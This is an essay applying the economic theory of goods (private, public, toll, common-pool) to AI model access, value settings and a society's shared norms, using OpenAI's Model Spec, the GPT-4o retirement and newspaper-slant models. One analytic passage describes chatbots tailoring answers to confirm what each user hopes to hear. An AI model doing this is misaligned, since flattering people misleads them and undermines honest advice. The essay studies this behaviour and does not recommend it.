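# Is the Value Environment Shaped by AI Models a Commons, a Public Good or a Private Product?

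## The four types of good and what is to be classified

AI models answer questions about morals, politics and private life for a very large number of people, and the companies that build the models decide in part which views the answers favor. One way to study the effect on a society is to ask what type of good is involved. Economists and political scientists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can keep people out at reasonable cost. The classification is useful because different types of good tend to go wrong in different ways, and a remedy for one type can be useless for another.

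Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to put her father, who has dementia, in a care home. The model might start from what the father wants, the daughter's exhaustion, or what children owe their parents. She discusses the answer with her brother and then decides. This is much like asking a doctor or a friend, except that millions of other people ask the same model similar questions, and its answers to all of them may well lean the same way.

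### Three things to classify

Several things in this story could be "the good". *Model access* is the ability to use a particular AI model, usually through an account, an interface or downloaded weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The daughter has access because she signed up. The model's *value settings* are what a developer trains or instructs it to favour, refuse or treat as contested. They partly determine whether the model presents a care home as an ordinary option or as a last resort. The *value environment* is the norms, moral vocabulary and background beliefs that people in a society share and draw on, whether or not they use AI. It includes whether the neighbours will think that she has abandoned her father, and whether "abandoned" is the word that comes to mind. Her brother lives in that environment too, even if he has never used a chatbot.

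There is a plausible causal path from the settings to the environment. A developer chooses the settings, people with access get answers that reflect them, and enough such answers may shift the environment. The size of that shift is an empirical question, and it could be small. Access, settings and environment still need separate classification, because a fact about one does not carry over to another. A company can close the daughter's account, but it does not follow that it can shut her out of whatever change its model has already made in how people around her talk about ageing parents.

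Most writing on AI and the commons classifies data, models and compute (the computing power developers need to train and run models), but little of it classifies the value environment. Even a correct argument about who should own a training dataset can leave open what type of good a society's shared norms are. Answering that question requires applying the general theory of goods largely from scratch.

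### From two types of good to four

The modern theory starts with Paul Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954), which divided goods into two types. With a private good, the individual amounts X_i add up to the total X, as when ten people share ten loaves of bread. With what Samuelson called a collective consumption good, each person consumes the whole amount, so X_i = X for everybody, and nobody's consumption subtracts from anybody else's. Hammond points out in *The Economist as Social Physician* that the article contained no examples. A year later, probably in answer to critics, Samuelson gave bread as an example of a private good, and an outdoor circus and national defence as examples of collective ones.

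People buy different amounts of bread at the same price, so a baker can measure demand from sales. Everyone gets the same national defence but values it differently, so its value to the community is the sum of what each person would be willing to pay. No market collects that sum, and each person has a reason to understate how much they value it and let others pay.

Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the test of exclusion, one of the two tests that economists now use, to Richard Musgrave. Musgrave specialized in public finance and had worried since 1939 about people who enjoy a public service and leave others to pay for it. He did not accept the circus as an example of a public good. A whole audience can watch one performance, but the owner can charge at the entrance, so the market can supply circuses without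 help from the state. For a good to be public, it must also be impractical to keep out people who do not pay. Musgrave set out the two tests as separate features in a 1969 paper, and in 1973 he and his wife, Peggy Musgrave, published the first two-by-two table in an undergraduate textbook. Textbooks still tend to credit Samuelson with both tests, as do Cole and McGinnis in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*.

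Samuelson thought exclusion was the less important of the two. His example was an uncrowded road, where a toll could keep drivers out, but a driver turned away would lose a journey without freeing space that anyone else needed. Musgrave later accepted this view for goods that have both features. The disagreement matters for AI because developers can charge for access to a model. On Musgrave's earlier view, that alone would mean model access is not a public good. On Samuelson's view, the answer would also depend on whether turning people away is wasteful, and so on how much it costs to serve one more user.

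James Buchanan's theory of clubs (1965) covers some of the goods that fall between private goods such as bread and public goods such as national defence. A club good is one that many people can enjoy together but from which others can be excluded. The standard example, which Essential Scholars (2023) also uses, is a swimming pool. Several households can share one, and up to a point an extra swimmer takes nothing from the rest. Past that point the pool gets crowded, which is one reason most clubs limit their membership.

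Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, political scientists at Indiana University, added the remaining combination in 1977: goods that use does diminish, and that have no gate, or only a very expensive one. They called these common-pool resources. Cole and McGinnis regard a fishery as perhaps the clearest example, because the fish in the net are so obviously distinct from the pool in which the uncaught fish still swim. The Ostroms also renamed club goods "toll goods", on the ground that small public bodies provide many of them as well as private associations. And they seem to have been the first to write examples into the cells of the table, where the Musgraves had put numbers. Elinor Ostrom, who received the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2009, later filled it in like this:

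| | High subtractability | Low subtractability |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclusion is difficult** | Common-pool resources: groundwater basins, lakes, irrigation systems, fisheries, forests | Public goods: peace and security of a community, national defence, knowledge, fire protection, weather forecasts |
| **Exclusion is easy** | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs, daycare centres |

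Knowledge is one of the public goods here, although Ostrom also wrote with Charlotte Hess about knowledge as a commons. The two descriptions are compatible because of what "commons" means.

### Why the tests come in degrees

The Ostroms made two more changes in 1977, which the table's column headings reflect. They replaced "rivalry of consumption" with "subtractability of use", and they graded both tests from low to high, where earlier writers had used yes or no.

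Musgrave coined "non-rivalness", but the Ostroms' term, "subtractability", is closer to Samuelson's original talk of subtraction. It also suits their subject better, because it draws attention to the state in which a use leaves the resource, whereas "rivalry" suggests two people who want the same loaf. "Use" here covers more than consumption, since a factory that pours waste into a river uses the river without consuming it. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, in *The Drama of the Commons*, call resources used in this way sinks. People overuse a sink by putting too much into it, and the same river can suffer both from this and from too many people drawing water out. They add that scholars have developed the theory of sinks much less fully than the theory of extraction, which is a reason for caution in speaking of "polluting" a moral culture.

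The types are matters of degree, since hardly anything passes a yes-or-no test cleanly. The economist Stephen Enke objected to Samuelson in 1955 that highways, hospitals and libraries serve a person better when other people stay away. According to Hammond, Samuelson conceded that his two types were poles and that most of what governments do blends the two. Buchanan, in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, called the pure definition "highly restrictive". Essential Scholars notes that even national defence can protect one part of a country better than another.

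Excluding people from a resource is a matter of cost, and that cost can change while the resource stays the same. Economists at first defined the problem as the impossibility of keeping people out. Dietz and colleagues observe that if exclusion were literally impossible, no institution could do anything about the problem. Their example is rangeland, where keeping other people out was very expensive before the invention of barbed wire and feasible afterwards.

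Subtractability varies in strength and in how long the loss lasts. Radio bandwidth becomes congested when too many stations broadcast at once, but it recovers as soon as they stop. An overfished stock may need many years to recover, if enough fish are left to breed. Anyone who says that use of AI "depletes" something should therefore say how much and for how long. A chatbot that slows down at a busy hour is like congested bandwidth. If a society lost a way of talking about duty to parents, that might be more like an overfished stock.

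One setting can also contain several types of good at once. It may be hard to control who goes fishing but easy to control who gets the fish once it is landed, so the stock is a common-pool resource and the landed fish is a private good. Dietz and colleagues note the irony that a well-functioning market in fish is a large part of why fishers overfish. Forests provide both timber, which one person's felling takes from others, and flood control, which everyone downstream shares. Enough felling reduces the flood control. The strongest reason to classify model access and the value environment separately is that a firm can sell something perfectly excludable, and the trade in it can still alter a shared thing that is not for sale.

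### Overuse and underprovision

The four types are meant to track incentives, and two incentive problems matter most. In an overuse problem, each user takes more than is best for the group because part of the harm falls on others. Suppose that a fishery has no rules about who may fish or how much. Each skipper weighs the price of the catch against his own fuel and labour, but ignores the extra hours that every other skipper now needs to find fish, since he does not pay for those. Dietz and colleagues summarise economic models from the 1950s in which such a fishery settles at more fishing than would give the largest lasting catch. The amount of fishing that gives the largest lasting catch is itself more than would give the fleet the largest profit.

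An underprovision problem arises when too little of a good is produced because people benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Public radio listeners, for example, can hear a programme without donating, and one donation makes no audible difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions: a person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, she probably gives up more by contributing than her contribution returns to her, and her choice has little effect on whether others contribute. If enough people decide not to contribute for these reasons, the good is scarce or is never produced, in which case the free rider problem exists without any actual free riders.

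A common-pool resource, such as a lake fishery, usually has both problems. Each person's use leaves less for others, so people can overuse it. Keeping people out is also hard, so anyone who restocks the lake, patrols it or helps set catch limits benefits everyone, including those who didn't help. Dietz and colleagues describe the rules that protect a common-pool resource as themselves a public good. Fishers may agree that they are overfishing and still fail to stop, because nobody wants to draw up and enforce the limits.

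A pure public good has only the underprovision problem. Another million people can check tomorrow's weather forecast without using it up, so rationing it makes no sense, but it is hard to get the forecasters paid.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the line differently. It treats the "tragedy of the commons", the biologist Garrett Hardin's name for the ruin of a pasture open to every herd, as a special kind of free rider problem. The good is lasting access to the pasture, and a herder who will not hold back is failing to contribute to it. This view is coherent, since in both problems the person who does the right thing makes the sacrifice alone but shares the benefit. But the encyclopedia still separates cases where people must give something from cases where they must restrain themselves, and the difference matters in practice because a policy could completely solve one problem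 and do nothing for the other. With moral advice from AI, an overuse problem would be a reason for people to lean less on one model, while an underprovision problem would be a reason for someone to produce and pay for moral perspectives that the models do not supply.

### A type of good is not a property regime

The two tests describe a resource but do not settle who owns it or who makes the rules. In *Private and Common Property Rights*, Ostrom (1997) complained that scholars had for decades confused the type of good with the form of ownership, partly because the phrase "common property resource" combines the two. She found no automatic link between them. Governments, communities, private individuals and companies have all owned common-pool resources, with both good and bad results, and other such resources have no effective owner.

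Fisheries show the whole range of property regimes. The open seas are the classic case of open access, in which nobody has the right to exclude anybody. Open access can also result from policy. In the 1950s, fishing unions along the coasts of the United States tried to limit entry and catches, but the Department of Justice prosecuted them under antitrust law, and the inshore fisheries stayed effectively open. In other countries the state took over the inshore fisheries. Resource economists of the period mostly favoured a single owner, preferably a private one, who would have a reason to protect the stock. The net fishers of Jambudwip, in India, regulate every year where each of them may place his nets so that they do not get in one another's way. Their fishery is a commons in the strict sense, a resource that a group shares and governs by its own rules. Fish are equally subtractable under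 all of these regimes, which differ in who may catch the fish and who decides.

Misunderstanding the term "common property" has done real damage. From the 1960s, many developing countries nationalised land and water that nobody had recorded as private property, partly because officials and their advisers took "common property" to mean that nobody was in charge. Villagers had often been managing these places under their own rules, which now lost their legal standing, while governments lacked the money and staff to guard them. In many places, the result was open access in practice, despite government ownership. Ostrom cites studies of forests in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India where this happened.

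Ownership also does not determine openness. McKean observes that public bodies can hold private rights and private persons can hold public ones, contrary to what people assume. A legislature has offices that it may close to citizens, and private persons hold rights of access that they cannot deny to others. Similarly, a government could own an AI model and keep it secret, and a company can release its model's weights for anyone to download.

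In ordinary speech, "commons" covers far more than its strict sense. Cole and McGinnis allow that common-pool resources, public goods and toll goods can all count as commons in a general way, but warn that this leads readers to confuse them. Writers have applied the phrase "tragedy of the commons" even more broadly, and Ostrom's *Reflections on the Commons* lists uses that include famine in the Sahel, acid rain, the organisation of the Mormon Church and the spending habits of the US Congress. Because "commons" and "public good" can overlap, the value environment could be a public good by type and a commons by governance, or a public good that nobody governs.

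Writing on AI repeats the confusion between public goods and commons. In *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (June 2026), Mikeda asks why people who write with AI produce work that readers often rate as more creative, while their collective output becomes more alike. In one study she cites, human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to the collection as essays by GPT-4. Her explanation, an untested framework, is that regular users get better at steering the model but get little practice in judging whether a result is original. When she draws the social lesson, she calls creative diversity "a public good", then in the next sentence describes "the commons of creative diversity" as being depleted.

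Use does not deplete a pure public good, so creative diversity cannot strictly be both a public good and "depleted". Her mechanism fits a public good better, since reading a story does not leave less of it for the next reader. Each distinctive piece of work enriches a pool from which others draw, but its author gets only part of the benefit, so people settle for the model's first good suggestion and distinctive work is underprovided. Her remedies also fit a public good. She proposes prompts to explore alternatives before accepting a draft, and indicators that show writers how close a piece is to typical output. Both are ways to raise contributions, and neither rations use of the pool. A defender of "depleted" could reply that uniform text works like waste in a river, making original work harder to find. That would make creative diversity a common-pool resource, but it is a separate claim,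 and a finding that essays have grown more alike does not establish it.

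## The case that AI values are a private product

The most familiar view treats AI values as one feature of a product that companies sell. A company builds a model, decides how it should handle moral and political questions, and charges for access. Customers who dislike the answers can cancel and try a rival, and a company that loses enough customers has a reason to change how its model answers. Few people think society needs special institutions to govern the values in cookery books or self-help podcasts, and on this view chatbots don't need them either.

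Moral disagreement gives the view much of its appeal. If a country voted on the values of one official chatbot, the losers would have to live with the winners' choice, whereas a market can serve both. In R Street Institute's *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, the American think tank gives two examples. Magisterium AI offers moral guidance strictly within Catholic teaching. Rebbe.io answers from rabbinic sources and will not even recommend a kosher restaurant, because that would mix religious judgement with mere preference. A Catholic, a Jewish and a secular daughter could each ask about a father with dementia and get an answer that starts from her own tradition. The institute wants governments to stop short of imposing one moral framework on all models, and to protect open-source models so that no single firm can impose one either. (It also calls general-purpose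 AI part of the "digital commons", but what it describes is freedom to develop in different directions within the law, which is not a commons in the strict sense.)

### How model access does on the two tests

A developer can easily exclude people from using its model by requiring a password, charging a fee, closing an account or refusing to serve a country. It can also partly exclude people by limiting how much they can use the model. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists developers' limits on automated requests. Google's Gemini allowed free users 5 requests a minute and paying users up to 1,000, while Anthropic's Claude allowed between 50 and 4,000 a minute, depending on the customer's tier.

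Those limits exist largely because computing capacity is subtractable. In this respect a chatbot's answer is a private good, like a loaf of bread. Each answer takes processor time and electricity that no other customer can use, and people wait at busy hours.

Customers can, however, share the value settings behind the answer without using them up. Whatever training led the model to present a care home as an ordinary option serves the millionth customer as well as the first. The developer can still charge for the settings because people can reach them only through the model, so they are a toll good. A theatre sells the same mixture, since each seat holds one person but the whole audience can watch the play.

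So model access is partly a private good and partly a toll good. "Private product" therefore has to mean something looser than "private good", namely anything that firms make and sell without help from the state. Musgrave's circus was a private product in this sense. Samuelson's worry about the uncrowded road applies to the toll-good part. A subscription price has to recover the cost of training as well as the cost of computing, so it will turn away some people who would have paid for the computing alone, even though serving them at that price would leave nobody worse off.

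Developers can also give up the power to exclude, so keeping it is a business decision. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and a licence is hard to enforce against people the company can't identify. Users still have to buy or rent a computer, but the settings in that model are close to a public good.

### Do customers choose values?

The private-product view needs more than a gate. It needs customers who care about the settings and can act on it.

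One way to act is to change the settings yourself. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a *Model Spec* describing how it wants its models to behave, and it issued a major rewrite in October 2026. The document ranks instructions by authority. Rules that only OpenAI can set come first, and most of them are prohibitions, such as the ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Instructions from developers who build applications on OpenAI's models come next, followed by instructions from users. Defaults, such as tone, come last, and the context of a conversation is enough to shift them. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

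Political and moral even-handedness is one of the defaults that users can override. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can simply ask for one viewpoint, but the model is not meant to adopt one because it guesses that they would welcome it. The daughter could ask for advice from a Confucian point of view and get it. If she only sounds like she wants permission to choose the care home, the model is not supposed to give it for that reason.

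OpenAI's defense of this arrangement fits the private-product view well. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if the company trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would end up deciding what is moral for everyone. In one example, a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved response provides the plan, while the disapproved response first asks the user to answer ethical questions. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) openly relied on competition. It gave application developers wide latitude on the ground that those who restricted their users too much would lose out in an open market.

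Still, OpenAI decides which settings a customer may change, and a customer who never thinks to change them, such as someone who just types in a question about her father, gets the default. Customization is good evidence that a firm can sell values tailored to its customers, but we can't infer from it how many customers use the option.

The GPT-4o episode is better evidence that people care about the character of the model they use. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model in ChatGPT, from the menu. Many users complained that the replacement was cold, and some compared the change to losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers.

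Later events support this view less well. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign to save it was still going eight months later. OpenAI planned to withdraw the earliest version from its API, the interface for software developers, on 23 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says that GPT-4o will leave the API altogether on 14 January 2027. A person whose favourite restaurant closes can look for similar cooking elsewhere, but GPT-4o's admirers evidently have not found a close substitute, and no rival can sell them the original because only OpenAI has the weights.

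One campaigner therefore proposed in October that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models, but not the training data or methods. He complained that OpenAI considers GPT-4o too outdated to keep running but too valuable to give away. By the two tests, he is asking the company to turn a toll good into something close to a public good, because the market no longer supplies the retired models.

It is also unclear how much this dispute was about values. The same campaigner praises GPT-4o for keeping up with jokes and tone. Warmth affects how a model gives advice, and so perhaps what people take from it, but someone can miss a chatbot's manner without having any opinion on which questions it treats as contested. The safest reading is that customers will pay for a model's character, which includes its moral outlook.

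Governments are also customers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, a developer must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid. It also called for contracts that make a vendor pay for removing a model if the government cancels for non-compliance. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

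Here value settings became a term of sale, with a financial penalty for delivering the wrong ones. The order also fits the private-product view because in it the government expressed reluctance to regulate models in the private marketplace and claimed only a buyer's right to choose what it buys. But the federal government is an unusually large buyer, and training a separate model for it could be expensive, so a developer might find it cheaper to give every customer the settings the government specified. Other customers would then get values that they had not asked for and that their own purchases had done little to influence.

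### What economics predicts about competition over values

The closest existing theory of what sellers would offer customers who choose partly by values is about newspapers. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer's "The Market for News" (2005) assumes that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to confirm them. Readers also dislike slant itself, so a newspaper has to balance the two preferences.

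Call the true data d, the reader's prior belief b, and the slant s, so that the paper reports d + s. The reader loses χs² from slant and φ(d + s − b)² from reading something that contradicts her, where χ and φ measure how much she minds each. The slant that suits her best is

s = φ/(χ + φ) × (b − d).

The published report is therefore a weighted average of the evidence and the reader's belief. If unemployment is 6% in the data, the reader believes it is 4%, and she dislikes slant and contradiction equally, her ideal newspaper gives the impression that it is 5%.

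When all readers share the same belief, competition between newspapers does not make them more accurate. Two newspapers will undercut each other on price, but neither gains by reporting more accurately than readers like, so both print the same slant. By the same reasoning, a prejudice shared by nearly all AI customers would survive any amount of competition between developers.

When readers disagree, competing newspapers divide the market. Suppose that opinions of a new law are spread evenly from −10 (a disaster) to +10 (a triumph). A single newspaper that serves everyone aims at the middle. Two competing newspapers aim at −15 and +15, further out than even their most extreme readers. This distance helps them keep prices high, because the more a reader dislikes the other newspaper, the less a discount will tempt her to switch. If the evidence on the law is exactly neutral and readers dislike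 slant as much as they dislike being contradicted, the newspapers will report −7.5 and +7.5. A reader of both can average them and get the truth, so Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers do more for accuracy than competition does by itself.

There is some evidence that newspapers respond to readers in this way. In "What Drives Media Slant?" (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured how closely the language of American newspapers resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Readers' preferences accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity for far less. That result favours the private-product view over the suspicion that owners print what they believe, although it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

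A newspaper prints one edition for all its readers, so it has to pick one point to aim at, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each person and could aim at every customer's own b. Developers would then have no need to divide the market, since each could serve everyone. The result about reading both papers would also no longer hold. If the daughter hopes to be told that the care home is fine, and two rival chatbots both detect this, her second opinion will lean the same way as her first.

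OpenAI's rule against inferring what people want to hear prohibits this. The theory suggests that the rule will lose OpenAI some customers, because people who enjoy having their views confirmed will move to a seller who confirms them. GPT-4o, the model that customers fought hardest to keep, loosely fits this suggestion. When OpenAI tested six of its models for compliance with the *Model Spec*, which describes how it wants its models to behave, GPT-4o did worst, at 72%, against 82% to 89% for GPT-5 and the later models. However, the test covers far more than flattery, and OpenAI wrote some of the rules after it made GPT-4o.

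*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) offers evidence on whether developers sell different values. Kirgis gave 21 models from six companies a questionnaire of 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's answers or an employee joking with competitors about his firm's bad year. The models rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. The scenes are based on moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

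Models from the same company tended to make similar judgments, and the companies differed. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty, while those of Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek came closer to the American sample. So there is some product differentiation. But on average, the models judged breaches of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the American sample did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Within almost every company, the more capable models showed this pattern more strongly.

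The newspaper model predicts that when customers fall on both sides of an issue, sellers will too, so at least one company should have gone after people who care more than average about loyalty and authority. None did, perhaps because their customers don't resemble the American public, since many are businesses or live elsewhere. The training data, or methods that the companies share, may also push every model the same way whatever customers want, but Kirgis's method could not show where the differences arise. He also calls his results preliminary, and giving a rating from 0 to 4 is very different from giving advice about a parent.

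The private-product view would be most weakened if customers mostly choose chatbots for reasons other than their values. People may pick a chatbot because it writes good code, comes with their phone or is free, and get its values along with it. A user who leaves over one answer about a care home gives up everything else the model does well. Customers also see only their own conversations. Anyone can buy a newspaper and check how it covered a strike, but a user who gets a slanted answer has no published record of other answers to compare it with.

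### An index of how public a model is

Zhang and Zhang tried to measure where particular models fall between private and public. Their Public Goods Index is a weighted sum of three components:

PGI = αC_q + βC_E + γC_X

The first, C_q, measures non-rivalry and equals q\*/(q\* + Q), where Q is the number of users and q\* is the number at which the service becomes congested. The second, C_E, is 1 − E, where E is excludability on a scale from 0 to 1. The third, C_X, measures net externalities and equals (X⁺ − X⁻)/(X⁺ + X⁻), where X⁺ is the good side effects and X⁻ is the bad ones. Zhang and Zhang give each term a weight of one third. They scored five models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download.

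| Model | Non-rivalry | Non-excludability | Net externalities | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.767 |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.633 |
| Claude | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.537 |
| Gemini | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.520 |
| ChatGPT | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.383 |

In the middle column, models whose access a company controls score 0.30 and models with published weights score far higher, as expected. Zhang and Zhang also scored three generations of OpenAI's models, and the index fell from 0.86 for GPT-2, whose weights the company released, to 0.37 for GPT-4, whose weights it did not. They conclude that publicness results from corporate strategy and is not a fixed property of the technology, which agrees with what the two tests suggest about access.

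The ranking deserves much less trust. Zhang and Zhang credit Llama's first place mainly to an exceptionally high score for externalities, but in their table Llama scores 0.55 on externalities and Qwen scores 0.60. Llama leads because of non-rivalry, where it scores 1.00 and Qwen 0.30. That gap exists because Zhang and Zhang made the odd choice to count downloads of the two open models as "load", as if each download crowded the others. Qwen's 40 million downloads got the same bottom score for load as ChatGPT's 1.6 billion monthly visits, although a downloaded copy runs on the user's own machine and takes nothing from other users. If Qwen had Llama's score for non-rivalry, its index would be 0.867 and it would come first.

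The equal weights are also arbitrary, and Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a policymaker with other priorities could choose differently. They report that the two open models keep the top two places in over 95% of trials with weights between 0.2 and 0.5. But weights in that range that break the pattern are easy to find. With 0.5 on non-rivalry, 0.2 on non-excludability and 0.3 on externalities, Claude scores 0.65 and Gemini 0.61, both above Qwen's 0.53.

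A deeper problem is that externalities are not part of either test. Adding up the good and bad effects of a firework display or a factory's smoke on bystanders would not show whether people can be kept out or whether one person's use leaves less for others. The index also deals almost entirely with access to models. Its only input that touches on values is a rating for documented bias, one of several inputs to the third component.

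### Effects on people outside the sale

The main objection to the private-product view is that a sale can affect people who took no part in it. Suppose that many families ask chatbots about ageing parents, and the answers make care homes seem the normal choice. A man who has never used a chatbot may then find that his relatives no longer offer to help look after his father at home. He has no subscription to cancel in protest, and neither the company nor its paying customers had a reason to consider his interests.

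A defender can reply that ordinary products often affect people who don't buy them. Newspapers change what people talk about, including people who never read them. Changing fashions would have made a man who wore a hat to the office in 1935 look eccentric in the same hat by 1975. Newspapers and hats are still products, and few people would want a public authority to decide what is in style.

The reply correctly classifies what the company sells, but the brother's complaint is about the value environment, which no company sells. A car remains a private good even though its exhaust drifts into other people's lungs, but that does not make the air a private good. Similarly, model access remains excludable however it affects the brother. Economists have standard remedies for externalities, such as taxes, liability and disclosure rules, that leave the product in private hands.

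The market argument also assumes that users' beliefs are fixed, as Mullainathan and Shleifer do when they treat newspapers as choosing their slant to suit readers' existing beliefs, b. If a model gradually moves its users' beliefs towards its own settings, users will become more satisfied with it, but their satisfaction will be weaker evidence that it gave them what they originally wanted. Newspapers raise the same worry, and many democracies have responded by restricting mergers between newspapers, while leaving them in private hands, and by paying for public broadcasters to cover what the commercial press neglects.

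## The case that the value environment is a common-pool resource

On one view, the value environment is a common-pool resource with an overuse problem, because everyone in a society can draw on its norms, its moral vocabulary and the trust between its members, but AI draws on them heavily and wears them down. A man whose relatives no longer offer to help with his father has lost something that no company sold, and on this view he is like someone who fishes in a lake that other people have overfished.

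The argument runs in four steps:

1. Nobody can fence people off from the norms and knowledge that a society shares.
2. AI developers and users draw on those norms and that knowledge.
3. Each use can degrade them slightly.
4. The cost falls on everyone, so the people who cause the damage bear very little of it and have little reason to stop.

It is easy to accept that AI draws on shared norms. Developers train their models on centuries of text in which people argue about what children owe their parents, and the daughter relies on a shared vocabulary when she asks whether a care home would mean "abandoning" her father. It is much harder to establish that each use degrades those norms. If norms are as good after use as before, they are a public good, like a weather forecast, and nobody has a reason to limit their use.

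### From shared text to shared values

The argument started with text and code. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) applied it to open information, such as Wikipedia, internet archives and Reddit discussions, and to the cables, standards bodies and free software that support it. The paper defined a commons as a rival, non-excludable resource that individual actors can "free-ride on, poison, or otherwise damage", with great harm to everyone. Developers depend on this resource for training data and for judgements of quality. OpenAI, for example, used the scores that Reddit users gave one another's posts to select text for its GPT models.

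Huang and Siddarth feared that models would fill the internet with text faster than people could check it, and that many of its errors would be too subtle to notice. They expected text from a few popular models to become more uniform, including in the sentiments it expresses on popular issues. They also worried that people who get answers from a chatbot would stop visiting the sites those answers came from, so fewer would become contributors. Hardly anyone had studied these effects at the time, but researchers have since measured some losses of diversity and public contributions.

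Only one of these harms, the uniform sentiments, directly concerns values. But Huang and Siddarth also quote a description of an "epistemic commons", a public sphere with widely trusted norms and institutions for settling what is true, which is close to one part of the value environment. Their account of subtractability is somewhat unclear, because they define a commons as rival and soon afterwards praise the shared benefits of "non-rivalrous digital goods". Both descriptions could be right if they apply to different parts of the digital commons, but Huang and Siddarth do not say which parts are rival.

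*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) argued that private developers take a large share of the profits from material that humanity produced together, while other people bear the harms. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) addressed values more explicitly. It argued that communities that produce open material have their own norms, and that a developer who takes the material out of context may train a model that does not follow those norms.

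In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) extends the claim to everything that goes into making AI. He divides production into five layers: data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. He argues that each layer is subtractable in some respect that matters for governance, even where copying it takes nothing from anyone. He then crosses the layers with Ostrom's eight design principles for lasting commons to make a forty-cell grid for placing institutions such as data cooperatives.

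The case is strong for energy and compute. For data, he points to the labour of cleaning, documenting and licensing a collection, and to rights-holders restricting the use of their work in training. His argument about models is weaker. He says that a developer's choice between a closed interface and published weights is an act of governance. That is true, but the choice determines who can use the model and does not affect whether one person's use leaves less for another.

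The five layers do not include the value environment. The closest is knowledge and evaluation, which covers benchmarks, documentation standards and open software. A test of whether models give good moral advice would belong in that layer, but the norms people use to judge that advice would not. The claim that those norms are subtractable needs a separate argument.

### Ideas, artifacts and facilities

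Hess and Ostrom (2003) faced a similar difficulty with scholarly information in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*. Researchers who study natural resources distinguish a resource system, such as a groundwater basin, from the units people take out of it, such as water. Hess and Ostrom thought information needed three categories. An idea is intangible content, such as a theory. An artifact is a nameable thing that represents an idea, such as a book or a web page. A facility, such as a library, stores artifacts and makes them available.

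Using an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. Many people can also open the same digital file at once, but a printed book serves one reader at a time, and a library has limited room and deteriorates unless somebody pays for its upkeep. Hess and Ostrom therefore list "common knowledge" as a public good, next to the sunset, and libraries as common-pool resources, next to irrigation systems.

The same division works reasonably well for AI:

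| | Scholarly information | AI and values | Does one use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Idea** | A theory | A value, such as a duty to look after one's parents | No |
| **Artifact** | A book | A model that expresses the value | Hardly, apart from the computing |
| **Facility** | A library | The platforms and human attention through which the value spreads | Yes, when they are crowded |

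The comparison is inexact in places. A model also resembles a facility, because it holds many ideas and supplies them on request. Attention belongs to individuals, so calling it a shared facility is partly a metaphor. But when forum members spend an hour reading machine-written posts, they cannot give that hour to one another, and the moderators' time is limited, just as a librarian's is.

On this division, the common-pool view looks weakest for values themselves and strongest for the channels through which they spread. Levine, in a chapter of a later book edited by Hess and Ostrom, cites Thomas Jefferson's remark that someone who receives an idea from him gains instruction "without lessening mine". If values are just ideas, they seem not to be a common-pool resource, because sharing them doesn't use them up.

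A norm, however, is a practice as well as an idea. A library could preserve every argument for looking after parents at home long after people had stopped doing it, but those arguments would not help the man with the ailing father. He needs relatives who follow the norm and expect others to follow it. So Jefferson's remark shows that using a value does not consume its content, but leaves open whether something could weaken the practice.

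### How knowledge can be a public good and a commons

Hess and Ostrom's work supports the common-pool view less than the phrase "knowledge commons" suggests. In their introduction to *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), they again listed useful knowledge, such as Einstein's theory of relativity, as a public good. They studied knowledge as a commons anyway because they defined a commons as a resource that a group shares and that is subject to social dilemmas. Such a resource can include several types of good.

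Public goods have social dilemmas too. Reading knowledge doesn't use it up, but preserving it and keeping it open still require rules and cooperation. When libraries bought journals on paper, the many scattered copies protected the contents, but a library that licenses a digital journal depends on the publisher's decisions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a great deal of government information that had been free online became unavailable.

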